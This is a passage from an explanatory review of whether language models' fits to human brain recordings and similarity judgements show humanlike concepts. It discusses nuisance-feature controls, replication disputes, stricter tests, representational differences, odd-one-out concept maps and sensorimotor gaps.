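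Here $R^2$ is the share of variance explained in held-out data. Suppose GPT-2 alone explains 4% of the variance, the simple features explain 3%, and the two together explain 3.5%. GPT-2 adds only 0.5 percentage points to the simple features, out of the 4 it explains alone, so the simple features account for 87.5% of its score.

The table shows the results for the passage data, with whole passages held out.

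| Features | Share of GPT-2's score accounted for, experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Adding static word vectors | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Adding vectors for word senses | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Adding sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

The sense vectors distinguish a computer mouse from the animal, for example. The researchers represented structure by averaging GPT-2's activations over 100 sentences with the same grammar but different content words. Sense and structure both depend on context, and together they added only eight or nine percentage points to what the static vectors already accounted for.

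The static vectors might have contained some information about context, because the researchers had computed them by averaging another transformer's activations. When the researchers substituted GloVe, an older set of word vectors that doesn't come from a transformer, the simple features still accounted for 85% and 90% of GPT-2's score.

A static vector carries a good deal of information about what a word means, so word meaning is still the largest linguistic component of the match. The meaning captured may be fairly coarse, though. The passages fell into 24 topic categories, and even when whole passages were held out, the training data included other passages from the same category. Recognising the topic would therefore have helped somewhat to predict the brain's response.

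The other two datasets gave weaker evidence of a match. In the electrode recordings, activity tends to rise over each eight-word sentence, and word position alone accounted for 82% of the trained GPT-2's score. On the stories, GPT-2 predicted no brain region significantly better than a constant would.

Small datasets put complex features at a disadvantage. One passage experiment had nine participants and 384 sentences, and the other had six participants and 243 sentences. GPT-2's activations contain 1,600 numbers per sentence, so a regression may have too little data to find the weights for subtle features, though it can learn the effect of sentence length from a few dozen examples. Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between simple and complex features may be much larger in datasets with more recordings per person.

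### Which earlier results depend on shuffling

The same group extended the work in a 2025 preprint, *Illusions of alignment between large language models and brains*. In *Open reviews* (2025), Samuel Nastase, a lead author of the *Neuron* review that defends language models as models of the brain, writes that the preprint shows two main findings of Schrimpf and colleagues effectively disappear in their own datasets once the splits are contiguous. One was that models like GPT fit the brain better than models like BERT. The other was that models that predict the next word better also fit the brain better, which was the central evidence for the claim that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction.

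Nastase calls the preprint "unequivocally correct" about certain methodological missteps but worries that people will apply it too widely. Nastase's spot-check found that Caucheteux and King, Goldstein and colleagues, and Antonello and Huth had all tested on contiguous stretches of data or on whole stories left out of the fitting. Many fMRI studies since 2016 have also included word rate and similar nuisance features in their regressions. Nastase co-wrote some of the listed papers and admits that the list reflects personal familiarity, but anyone can easily check whether a study shuffled its data.

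The correlation between next-word accuracy and brain fit also appears in Caucheteux and King's data and in Antonello and Huth's, where shuffling can't explain it. So it is probably real, even if it doesn't show that prediction is the cause.

Nastase also points out that the datasets behind the failed replications are unusual. In the passage experiments, the researchers kept a single brain image per sentence. All three analyses covered only the parts of the brain that respond more strongly to sentences than to nonwords. An area that responds strongly to every sentence would pass that selection, but if its activity hardly differs between sentences, a model has little to predict. Nastase raises the possibility that simple features look unusually good in such areas.

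### A stricter test that no model passed

Jia's May 2026 preprint proposes a much more demanding standard, called L-PACT, which combines four tests.

- **Prediction:** a model's activations must predict held-out brain activity better than nuisance features and a set of decoys.
- **Relations:** the model's pattern of scores across electrodes or sensors must resemble the way a part of the brain relates to those same sites. The idea comes from research on vision, where *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) proposed comparing each brain region's profile of relationships to all the others.
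- **Stripping:** removing one ingredient from the activations, such as surprisal, must damage the prediction of the matching brain signal more than it damages the others.
- **Reliability:** whatever effect remains must be reasonably large compared with the agreement between one brain recording and another.

The decoys, which Jia calls severe controls, include random features with the same number of dimensions, random features with the same autocorrelation, and the model's own activations shifted in time against the recording. Others come from text with its tokens shuffled or its context reversed. The predictive test counts only the model's lead over its best competitor:

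$$\Delta = s_{\text{model}} - \max\left(s_{\text{nuisance}},\ \max_{c}\, s_c\right)$$

where $s_{\text{model}}$ is the model's score and $s_c$ is the score of decoy $c$.

Jia applied the tests to six small language models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, and to three sets of recordings. Two came from electrodes in the brain, recorded during films and a podcast, and the third was MEG from people listening to stories. Each row of results covers one combination of dataset, model, layer and so on. Looser criteria would have produced many apparent successes, since similarity was positive in 1,224 of 2,304 relational rows and stripping lowered the score in 2,710 of 4,320 rows. But none of the 146 rows that combined the evidence passed any of the four tests, and Jia labels all of them "control-explained".

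That label overstates the results. Even before any comparison with decoys, only 35 of the 414 rows in the predictive test had a positive correlation between prediction and recording, so the rest had no brain fit for the controls to explain.

Comparing the model with its best competitor also makes the test harder to pass as the number of decoys grows. If a model and eight decoys were equally good and differed only by chance, the model would come first one time in nine. A slightly better model would still lose often. Some decoys also carry linguistic information. Text with its tokens shuffled still contains the same words, so losing to it suggests that word order didn't help, but it doesn't show that the fit has nothing to do with language.

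Jia checked whether the tests could detect a real match. An artificial signal planted in simulated data passed, but it was so strong that the predictive score reached 0.99, so this is little evidence that the tests can detect the faint effects found in real recordings. A better check treats one brain recording as the model and compares it with another recording. On the film data, recordings from different sessions passed the relational test in 744 of 864 comparisons. On the podcast data, one person's brain compared with another's passed in only 453 of 864 and failed overall. If another human brain can't pass on the podcast data, we can learn very little from a language model's failure there.

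The study has other limits, most of which Jia acknowledges. It has a single author and uses processed data from other groups' recordings. Its coverage is thin, since 134 of the 146 combined rows come from the MEG dataset. Requiring a pass on every test can also turn partial evidence into an outright negative result.

A month later, *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (Jia, 2026) analysed the same three datasets with eight models. This time, 67 of 432 rows beat their controls on prediction, all of them from the electrode datasets. But the correlation between prediction and recording, averaged by participant, was 0.006 for the films, 0.003 for the podcast and essentially zero for the MEG data, and none differed reliably from zero. About 49% of the more detailed rows had a positive score, roughly the share expected by chance.

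This is hard to reconcile with other work. Goldstein and colleagues found a clear fit with GPT-2 in what appear to be the same podcast recordings, and Nastase lists their study among those with contiguous splits. Jia's analysis seems to lose most of the fit before the controls are applied, so it doesn't show whether the fit other groups find would survive them. It does give a good reason to test a model's organisation separately from its predictions. In the June analysis, the similarity between model and brain profiles averaged 0.10 to 0.12, while the best decoys averaged 0.31 to 0.40.

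### What survives, and how large it is

The basic match between language models and brains survives strict controls. Cheng and colleagues found that, on long natural stories, the trained models they tested fit brain data better than random features did, however many dimensions the random features had. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that the correlations with fMRI remain after the number of dimensions is reduced and are specific to models trained on human language. Both results count against the idea that any sufficiently large set of numbers would produce the match.

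The near-perfect scores don't survive strict controls. When Feghhi and colleagues held out whole passages from the passage data, the largest GPT-2 explained 3.4% of the variance, averaged over the two experiments. Schrimpf and colleagues had put the noise ceiling for this dataset at a correlation of 0.32, or about 10% of the variance. GPT-2 therefore reached about a third of the ceiling instead of nearly all of it, though the comparison is rough because the two teams calculated their scores differently. The 3.4% is also somewhat high, because Feghhi and colleagues counted negative scores as zero before averaging.

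Sentence length, sentence position and static word vectors explained 3.2% of the variance by themselves. Adding word senses, sentence structure and GPT-2 raised the total to 3.8%, so everything a language model does with context explained about 0.6% of the variance in these experiments.

Context probably matters more in richer data. Goldstein and colleagues' contextual embeddings, for example, predicted activity at electrodes where static vectors had not. There is also some evidence from people looking at pictures rather than reading or listening. *High-level visual representations in the human brain* compares language-model embeddings of image captions with activity in people's visual areas. Embeddings of whole captions fit better than the averaged embeddings of their separate words in every region tested. Since the participants weren't reading a passage, their position in one can't have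 produced the advantage.

The effects on natural stories are small too. In Cheng and colleagues' fMRI comparison, the trained models exceeded a correlation of 0.1, or 1% of the variance, while random features reached about 0.04, or under 0.2%. These are averages, so a model can predict individual voxels much better, and much of the remaining variance is noise that no model could predict. But the meaning of individual words is the part of the fit that researchers can most confidently attribute to language, and how much a model's handling of context adds during a long story is still an open question.

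## If a model predicts brain activity, does it use the same concepts?

Even if a language model's brain fit remains large after every control described so far, the model could still answer questions in a way that has no counterpart in the brain. An invented example with three features shows how.

### A perfect fit with the wrong concept

Say researchers want to know whether a model has the concept of a promise. They describe each sentence in their experiment by three features:

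- $x_1$: the speaker is talking about their own future action
- $x_2$: the listener wants that action
- $x_3$: the sentence contains "I promise" or a close variant

The features vary independently across the sentences, each with a variance of 1. The brain in this example represents only $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the researchers record two voxels:

$$b_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad b_2 = x_1 - x_2$$

The model has one unit for each of the three features. When someone asks it whether the speaker has made a promise, it computes the score

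$$a = x_1 + x_2 + 7x_3$$

An encoding model predicts both voxels perfectly, because it can give $x_3$ a weight of zero. But the score has a variance of 1 + 1 + 49 = 51, and $x_3$ supplies 49 of that, so the score depends mostly on whether the phrase is present. The language model will therefore tend to miss the promise in "I'll be there by six", said to a friend who needs a lift, and to count "I promise you it's going to rain" as a promise.

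The regression does not depend on $a$. If the 7 were a 0, the model would judge promises by the same features as the brain, and its brain fit would not change.

Regression in the other direction, predicting the model's units from the voxels, does show the difference. Half the sum of the two voxels gives $x_1$ and half their difference gives $x_2$, but no combination of them gives $x_3$.

| Model unit | Share of the variance in the model's answers | Share of the unit's variance that the voxels predict |
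|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2% | 100% |
| $x_2$ | 2% | 100% |
| $x_3$ | 96% | 0% |

The reverse regression still can't show that $x_3$ drives the model's answers, since the voxels would also fail to predict an $x_3$ that the model never used. To find out, the researchers would have to change $x_3$ inside the model and see whether the answer changes. Another complication with real recordings is that the brain might represent $x_3$ somewhere nobody measured.

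In vision research, *Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) compared image networks with neurons in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, an area that supports object recognition. The networks' features predicted the neurons much better than the neurons predicted the networks' features. Prediction between monkeys worked equally well in both directions, so the asymmetry probably isn't due only to recording from few neurons. *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), by the same researchers, reports that the network units that monkey neurons predict best are also better at predicting which objects people and monkeys confuse. This suggests that the features a network shares with the brain are the ones that make it useful for predicting people, but it doesn't show which features determine the network's own answers.

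The asymmetry also depends on training. *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski, 2026) compared an image network with 168 recording sites in macaque cortex. The sites explained 12% of the variance in the network's units. An extra training penalty, which concentrated the network's variance in fewer dimensions, raised this to as much as 29%. The harmonic mean of the scores in the two directions rose from about 20% to 31%. These figures imply that the score in the usual direction, from network to brain, fell from somewhere around 60% to about a third, a loss the paper calls modest. A network with fewer features that the brain lacks is easier to predict from the brain, but it may also share fewer features with the brain.

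A different remedy is to restrict the regression. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) compares models with brains using the kinds of mapping that relate one animal's brain to another's. It reports that a model can both predict brain activity well under such mappings and be mechanistically accurate.

### Does predicting the brain mean doing what the brain does?

The best-known logical objection comes from Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*. They reconstruct a common argument in the field: if a model correlates with human brain data or behaviour, it does what humans do; this model correlates with the data; therefore, it does what humans do.

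The conclusion follows from the premises, but Guest and Martin argue that the "if" premise is false and that researchers don't really believe it. Their evidence is how researchers respond when models fail. An image network may label a slightly altered photo of a panda as a gibbon, although people see no change. Anyone who held the premise would have to conclude that the network doesn't correlate with human data. Researchers instead conclude that the network needs different training or a different design.

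Researchers can defend the premise that a model that does what humans do will correlate with human data, but not the reverse. Inferring a shared mechanism from the correlation is therefore the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like concluding that it must have rained because the street is wet. Guest and Martin give the example of a clockwork clock and a digital clock that show the same time, where taking one apart would not reveal how the other works.

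Guest and Martin accept that neural networks can be useful models of the brain. The natural reply to their argument is that scientists rarely claim proof. A wet street is evidence of rain even though a burst pipe could also explain it. Guest and Martin anticipate this reply and say that probabilistic inference has the same constraints, because its premises also have to be true of the world, and that inferring the best explanation works only when there are good explanations to choose from. The reply still holds, but how strongly a good fit supports shared concepts depends on how likely that fit would be without them.

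### How much a good fit should change the estimate

Suppose that before seeing any brain data, a researcher gives a probability of 0.30 to the hypothesis that a model shares the relevant concepts with people. If it does, the probability of a good fit is 0.95. If it only has features that co-vary with those concepts in ordinary text, the probability is 0.80. Writing $S$ for shared concepts and $F$ for a good fit, Bayes' rule gives

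$$P(S \mid F) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.30}{0.95 \times 0.30 + 0.80 \times 0.70} = \frac{0.285}{0.845} \approx 0.34$$

The good fit has raised the estimate by only four percentage points. The numbers are illustrative, but the result depends mainly on the 0.80, and there are reasons to set that number high. Simple text features and untrained networks already account for part of the fit to language data. In vision, *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, by Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, tested nine networks with different architectures on people's responses to 62 pictures of objects. All nine did well after training and fitting to the brain data. They may all have learned the same concepts, but the test does little to distinguish between them because they all did well.

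Repeating the experiment with other ordinary stories doesn't provide independent evidence, because features that accompany promises in one story usually accompany them in the next. Ten independent results of this strength would raise the estimate from 0.30 to about 0.70, but ten studies that all use ordinary stories would raise it less.

A better experiment would use sentences that separate the concept from the features that usually accompany it. "I'll drive you to the hospital, don't worry" is a promise without the words "I promise", and "I promise you, that team will lose" has those words but isn't a promise. Researchers could fit the encoding model on ordinary stories and then test how well it predicts brain activity for sentences like these. A model with only the accompanying features should predict badly on this test. If the probability of success were 0.80 with shared concepts and 0.20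 without them, a success would raise the estimated probability of shared concepts from 0.30 to 0.63. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, similarly argue that a good model of vision should account for behaviour and brain activity in designed experiments as well as natural conditions.

The model in the invented example would pass even this test, because it represents $x_1$ and $x_2$, although it hardly uses them. Ruling out that case requires either testing how the model behaves or intervening on the model, such as by removing the features that predict brain activity and checking what else changes.

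### Where in the brain the fit is found

A match also means different things in different parts of the brain. Several of the main studies, including one by Schrimpf and colleagues, looked only at the language network, which is specialised. Researchers have found, for example, that it isn't engaged when people sort objects into categories. Solving problems and working out what someone else believes or intends depend mainly on other regions.

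The language network takes little part in sorting objects into categories, which is one of the most basic uses of concepts, so a match between a model and this network is weak evidence about the model's concepts. This is consistent with AlKhamissi and colleagues' finding that a model's fit to the network follows its knowledge of grammar more closely than its knowledge of the world. The match is even weaker evidence about values. When someone decides whether to keep a promise that has become a burden, the language network may help them understand the words of the promise, but the decision depends mostly on other brain systems. This argument applies only to matches in the language network, and the model might also match regions outside it.

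Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, looked for such regions. They used fMRI recordings of 17 people who saw 180 concepts, from "bird" to "emotion", in three forms: as a word in a sentence, as a word surrounded by related words, and as a picture. For each voxel, they listed its average response to every concept in each form and then averaged the correlations between the lists:

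$$C = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[r(\beta_S, \beta_P) + r(\beta_S, \beta_W) + r(\beta_W, \beta_P)\right]$$

Here $\beta_S$, $\beta_P$ and $\beta_W$ are the lists for sentences, pictures and word clouds. A voxel has a high $C$ if it responds strongly to "bird" and weakly to "art" in all three forms. The most consistent voxels clustered in three regions of the left hemisphere, and two of these showed little or no response in the usual test for language areas.

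The researchers then fitted encoding models with 15 networks, some trained on text alone and some on text and images. Across 360 areas of the cortex, those with more consistent voxels were easier to predict, with a correlation of 0.79 for sentences and 0.74 for word clouds. For pictures, the correlation was only 0.17, because areas that process images were easy to predict without being consistent. In the region on the underside of the brain, prediction improved with consistency but was almost unrelated to how strongly a voxel preferred language.

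They also used representational similarity analysis to test whether the networks and the brain arrange concepts similarly. In all three regions, every network's arrangement of the 180 concepts resembled the brain's significantly more than a shuffled version did. Larger networks and those trained to follow instructions showed no clear advantage.

This is much better evidence about concepts than a match in the language network. But the concept word was on the screen in all three forms, including beside the pictures, so some of the consistency could come from reading the same word again. The region on the underside of the brain is next to an area that recognises written words. An area like that may respond to nonsense words as well as real ones, so a low preference for sentences over nonsense doesn't rule out this explanation. Pictures without labels would be a better test.

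Even if that were fixed, the study would not provide evidence about values. A brain region could respond to "promise" in the same way whether a person read the word or saw two people shaking hands, yet play no part in deciding whether to keep a promise.

### What happens when a model loses its brain fit

Encoding studies leave the model unchanged, but in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) changed it, which is closer to the intervention needed in the invented example. They started with small versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama, and used fMRI recordings of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six people reading stories from a radio show.

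Merlin and Toneva attached a second output to each model to predict the brain recordings from the model's activations. During training, they reversed the learning signal that this output sent back into the model, so the model changed in ways that made the recordings harder to predict. The model also kept training on its usual language task with the same text. A control model went through the same procedure with the brain images in shuffled order, so there was no real relationship for the training to remove. They compared only pairs in which the altered model predicted the recordings significantly worse than its control but performed about as well on the language task.

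They then ran both models through more than 200 tests of linguistic knowledge. Each test trains a small classifier to predict a property of the text from the model's activations, such as a word's part of speech or whether a sentence contains a negation. Overall, the models that had lost brain fit did significantly worse than their controls. The difference was significant for BERT and Llama, but for GPT-2 it just missed significance on the *Harry Potter* data (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent on the radio stories, where the procedure had removed less of the brain fit. In individual experiments, the losses appeared most often in grammar and meaning, but no area of language showed a significant difference when the results were pooled.

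Merlin and Toneva also trained models to predict the brain better. These models beat the control models in every setting, but they did not always beat the original models from before this training. The researchers scored the tests by counting significant wins, so the scores measure how consistently one model beat another, not by how much.

They conclude that brain fit is necessary to maintain linguistic competence. The results do show that the features that predict brain activity overlap with those that carry linguistic information, so these models probably use them. But we would expect the same overlap if the brain and the tests both depend on ordinary features such as word class and sentence structure. Removing those features would lower both brain fit and test scores, even if linguistic competence didn't depend on anything specifically brain-like.

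The shuffled control can't distinguish between these explanations, because it removes no real information about the text. A more informative control would remove the model's ability to predict some other signal that depends on the text, such as the responses of a simple network with no resemblance to the brain. If the model lost just as much linguistic knowledge, its resemblance to the brain would not explain the loss.

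The results on the language task also count against a broad reading of "necessary". The altered models fit the brain much worse than their controls but predicted words about as well, at least on text like their training text. The tests measured what a classifier could read from the activations, which is again shared information, not whether the models reasoned or acted differently.

### Same behaviour, different organisation

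*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows that good behaviour, like brain fit, can't show how a model uses its features. The paper studies small networks that each draw one picture. Each network receives a pixel's coordinates and outputs that pixel's colour, so the picture shows everything the network can do.

On the website Picbreeder, visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they found interesting. One network bred this way produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained another network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull in the conventional way. The two pictures were effectively identical.

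The two networks represented the skull very differently. In the bred network, the skull's left-right symmetry appeared early and persisted through the layers, and some individual weights controlled meaningful features, such as how far the mouth opened. In the trained network, the symmetry appeared only at the output, and changing weights distorted the picture in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network handle what should be one concept, and entangled because changing one feature also disturbs unrelated ones.

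Kumar and colleagues extend the hypothesis to language models by analogy. They give an example from GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, which correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests that the model had no single procedure for adding objects, though it made the error only in three trials of one question. They acknowledge that such signs may disappear in larger models but argue that the fracture could remain underneath, which makes the hypothesis hard to test from behaviour. There is also reason to expect less fracture in language models than in a network that draws a single skull, because a model trained on addition in millions of contexts gains more from reusing one procedure.

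A language model can predict brain activity even if it splits one of the brain's concepts into unrelated features. Suppose the model has one feature for promises in contracts and an unrelated one for promises between friends, while the brain has a single feature for both. An encoding model, which predicts brain activity from the language model's features, can add the two together and predict the brain's feature perfectly.

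## Do language models sort things the way people do?

Encoding models reveal little about how a language model organises its concepts. Paris and Finn (2026) found in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* that the directions in a model's activations that best predict brain activity differ from those along which the activations vary most. A more direct approach is to have people and models sort the same things and compare the results.

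### The odd-one-out task

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. With an alpaca, an antelope and a suit of armour, most people would pick the armour. If a llama replaces the armour, the antelope becomes the odd one out. Each choice shows which similarity matters most among those three objects.

To turn many such choices into a map, researchers give every object $i$ a list of numbers $x_i$, none of them negative, with one number for each dimension of the map. The similarity of two objects is the product of their numbers on each dimension, added up. The probability that object $k$ is the odd one out depends on how similar the other two are:

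$$P(k \text{ is odd}) = \frac{e^{x_i \cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i \cdot x_j} + e^{x_i \cdot x_k} + e^{x_j \cdot x_k}}$$

For example, an invented map might have two dimensions, "animal" and "worn on the body". The antelope scores 1.5 and 0, the armour scores 0 and 1, and the alpaca scores 1.5 and 0.4 because people wear its fleece. The similarities are 2.25 for alpaca and antelope, 0.4 for alpaca and armour, and 0 for antelope and armour. The formula then gives the armour a 79% chance of being the odd one out, the antelope 12% and the alpaca 8%.

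An algorithm finds these numbers by starting with random values and adjusting them until the formula gives high probabilities to the choices people made, while keeping most of the values at or near zero. The researchers label each dimension only afterwards, by looking at which objects score highest on it.

### A map from 4.7 million choices

*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison of this kind. It covers 1,854 everyday objects, which form about 1.06 billion possible triplets. An earlier project had collected 4.7 million choices from 12,340 people looking at photographs. Those choices cover only 0.44% of the possible triplets, but each object appears in about 7,600 of the choices.

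Du and colleagues gave the same triplets to two models. ChatGPT-3.5 received each object's name and a short definition, and Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs. The researchers then built a map for each model with 66 dimensions, the same number as in the human map. Each map predicted its model's new choices at about 86% or 87% of the best accuracy possible, given how consistently the model answered, so the models' choices follow a stable pattern. The figure for people was 95%.

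The three maps have a lot in common. All of them have dimensions for animals, food, vehicles and electronics. When the researchers used the maps to sort 1,112 objects into 18 categories, they got 87% right with the human map, 83% with ChatGPT's and 78% with Gemini's. Chance would give about 10%. Of the 66 dimensions in each model's map, 31 of ChatGPT's and 42 of Gemini's correlated with a human dimension at more than 0.4.

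That threshold is fairly loose. Two dimensions that correlate at 0.4 share only 16% of their variance, and Du and colleagues call the threshold arbitrary in their 2024 preprint. Such a correlation across 1,854 objects would hardly ever arise by chance, so the similarity is real, but it is weaker than "42 of 66 dimensions match" suggests.

The differences are mostly about appearance. The human map has separate dimensions for white, red and black, which the models' maps lack. ChatGPT's map divides some human categories more finely, with separate dimensions for wild animals and livestock, and for frozen treats and hot drinks. People also drew on more dimensions per object. It took 7 to 13 to predict their choices nearly as well as the full map did, compared with 3 to 8 for ChatGPT.

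Du and colleagues also compared the maps with fMRI recordings of people looking at natural scenes. The match was strongest in regions that respond selectively to faces, bodies or places. In representational similarity analysis, which compares arrangements directly, ChatGPT's map did about 60% as well as the human map and Gemini's about 85%. With encoding models, ChatGPT's map did 90% as well and Gemini's nearly equalled the human one. Encoding models use a flexible regression, which probably hides part of the difference in arrangement.

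Neither model had judged the scenes that people saw in the scanner, which complicates the brain comparison. According to the preprint, Du and colleagues estimated each scene's position on each map from the features of CLIP, a separate network trained to match images with captions. Some of the match may therefore be due to CLIP, although Gemini's map did better than CLIP alone.

The study is good evidence that models and people arrange things similarly, but it inferred the models' arrangement from their answers, and their activations may be organised differently. Du and colleagues checked this with two open models. For Llama 3.1, the similarities inferred from its answers correlated at 0.55 with those computed from its activations. For Qwen2-VL, which accepts images, the correlation was 0.38, though the activations came only from the part of the model that processes images. Qwen2-VL's answers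 also matched people's much more closely than its activations did.

ChatGPT-3.5 and the first Gemini are now old models. Du and colleagues tested GPT-4 on only 2,171 triplets and still found notable differences from people. *Human and machine perception of material similarities* reports a smaller test of GPT-4o, which can see images, using material samples instead of objects. Its choices agreed with people's on 47% of triplets, compared with 33% by chance. People don't fully agree with each other on such tasks either, so the realistic maximum is well below 100%.

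### Concepts inferred from descriptions

ChatGPT and Gemini were also later trained on people's preferences, so their answers can't show what next-token prediction does by itself. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, used only models without that later training, mainly Meta's LLaMA3-70B. They gave the model a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and had it supply the word, with worked examples in the prompt to show the format. With 24 examples, LLaMA3-70B gave the exact word 89% of the time.

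The researchers also tested whether the model was just copying from the prompt. They included an example that paired the description being tested with a wrong label, such as a random string. When that was the only example, the model repeated the wrong label. As they added correct examples for other concepts, the model increasingly gave the right word instead.

The model's activations just before it produces the word serve as its representation of the concept. Xu, Zhang and colleagues compared both these representations and two older kinds of word vector with human judgements. FastText has one vector for each word, and DeConf has one for each sense of a word.

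| Test | FastText | DeConf | LLaMA3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people's similarity ratings of word pairs | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Agreement with people's odd-one-out choices | 43.5% | 49.7% | 52.4% |
| Objects placed in the right category | 77.9% | 85.1% | 90.6% |

LLaMA3-70B did best on every test, but its lead varied a lot. On the odd-one-out choices, guessing gives 33.3%, and people's own consistency sets a ceiling of 67.7%. LLaMA3-70B covered 56% of that range, and DeConf covered 48%. LLaMA3-70B did worst when people had chosen by colour or texture.

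The representations also captured more specific knowledge, such as how fast or how large people think each animal is. Across 52 category-feature pairs, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.82. The correlation was weakest for clothes rated by age.

To compare the model with the brain, the researchers fitted encoding models to fMRI recordings of people looking at pictures of the objects. In higher-level visual areas, LLaMA3-70B's representations explained much of the same activity as a map built from people's odd-one-out choices. In early visual areas, which process simpler features of an image, the human map explained more.

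Xu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that next-token prediction on text is enough to produce humanlike conceptual representations. The evidence supports this reasonably well for how models organize concepts of everyday objects. They also point out that a model doesn't necessarily use these representations when it generates ordinary text, so the study doesn't show that models use them the way people do.

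### Neurons that respond to one concept

Researchers at Apple looked at individual units inside a network. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, took 400 sentences about a concept, such as "cat", and 1,000 sentences about other things. Any neuron whose activity helped to tell the two sets apart counted as an expert for that concept. The similarity of two concepts $a$ and $b$ is then the share of their experts that they have in common:

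$$J(a,b) = \frac{|E_a \cap E_b|}{|E_a \cup E_b|}$$

Here $E_a$ is the set of experts for $a$. If "cat" and "dog" have 100 experts each and share 50, they have 150 distinct experts between them, so their similarity is 50/150, or one third.

Fedzechkina and colleagues computed this for three Pythia models, using 1,000 word pairs that people had rated for similarity. The correlations with the human ratings were 0.70 for the model with 70 million parameters, 0.77 for 1 billion and 0.79 for 12 billion. People's ratings correlated with one another at 0.84. The workshop version of *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* describes the models as matching the agreement between people, which slightly overstates the result because all three correlations are below 0.84.

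The neurons also reflected a hierarchy. In the largest model, 42% of the experts that "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" shared were also experts for "animal". The overlap averaged 8% for random pairings of "animal" with members of another category, such as items of clothing.

Another language model, Mistral-7B, generated the sentences, and a story about a cat may well mention a dog. A neuron that responds to any story about pets would then count as an expert for both cats and dogs, so the overlap may partly measure which topics go together. Fedzechkina and colleagues acknowledge that the test also looks too easy to separate a good model from a poor one, since even the smallest Pythia did well.

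They didn't activate or disable the neurons, so this study also shows only that the arrangement is shared, not that the models use it. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested use for everyday judgements about cause and effect, by disturbing neurons in language models and measuring how much less humanlike the answers became. Some neurons encoded abstract information and others encoded the content of a particular scenario, and the humanlike answers depended disproportionately on the second kind. This suggests that a model can answer as people do without relying much on the abstract concept that researchers find inside it.

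### Broad categories and finer detail

Other researchers find that the likeness is weaker in the details. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, digitised three classic psychology datasets from the 1970s, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories. People had rated how typical each item was of its category. An orange, for example, is a much more typical fruit than a squash.

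Shani and colleagues compared these ratings with embeddings from more than 40 models, with between 300 million and 72 billion parameters. They first used an algorithm to group the items by their embeddings and measured how well the groups matched the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Every model scored above chance, and their best layers averaged about 0.55. BERT-large, which has only 340 million parameters and learns by filling in missing words, reached 0.60, as good as or better than next-token models a hundred times its size. This suggests that humanlike categories aren't specific to models trained on next-token prediction.

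The models matched people much less well on typicality. For most models, the correlation with people's ratings was below 0.2, so a model could group the fruits together without treating an orange as a better example of a fruit than a squash.

The last comparison concerns the balance between simplicity and detail. A grouping of items $X$ into categories $C$ gets the score

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta D$$

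The first term is how much someone learns about an item's identity from its category. For eight animals, this is one bit if they are in two groups of four and two bits if they are in four pairs. The second term, $D$, is how widely the items in each category spread around its centre, and $\beta$ sets how much that spread counts. Putting all the items in one category makes the first term small and the second large, while giving each item its own category does the opposite.

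The models' groupings scored better (lower) than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people keep detail that looks wasteful by this measure but helps them adapt to new situations. The comparison seems to favor the models, though. The grouping algorithm looks for groups with a small spread in the model's own embeddings. If the human categories are scored in that same space, they are at a disadvantage.

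The typicality result also depends on where the researchers looked. The main figures come from static embeddings, the vectors that enter the network before any layer has processed them. Fedzechkina and colleagues found that this kind of choice makes a large difference. In the same Pythia models, last-layer vectors for single words correlated with human similarity ratings at 0.25 at best, while the expert neurons reached 0.79. Xu, Zhang and colleagues let the model process a full description first and found strong agreement on fairly fine distinctions, but they tested features such as speed and size, not typicality. Applying their method to the typicality ratings would show whether the model lacks the detail or only the input vectors do.

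### What text leaves out

Du and colleagues' maps and LLaMA3-70B's errors both show gaps in colour. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of gap much more broadly in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They used ratings of about 4,442 words on 18 dimensions. Seven dimensions don't directly concern the body, such as how good or bad a thing is and how exciting it is. Six cover how much people experience the thing through each sense, and five cover actions with parts of the body, such as the hands or feet. Samuel Nastase co-wrote both this paper and the *Neuron* review.

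Four models rated the same words. The table shows the number of dimensions on which each model agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with each other. "About as well" means that the researchers found no credible evidence of lower agreement.

| Model | Non-sensorimotor (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
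| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

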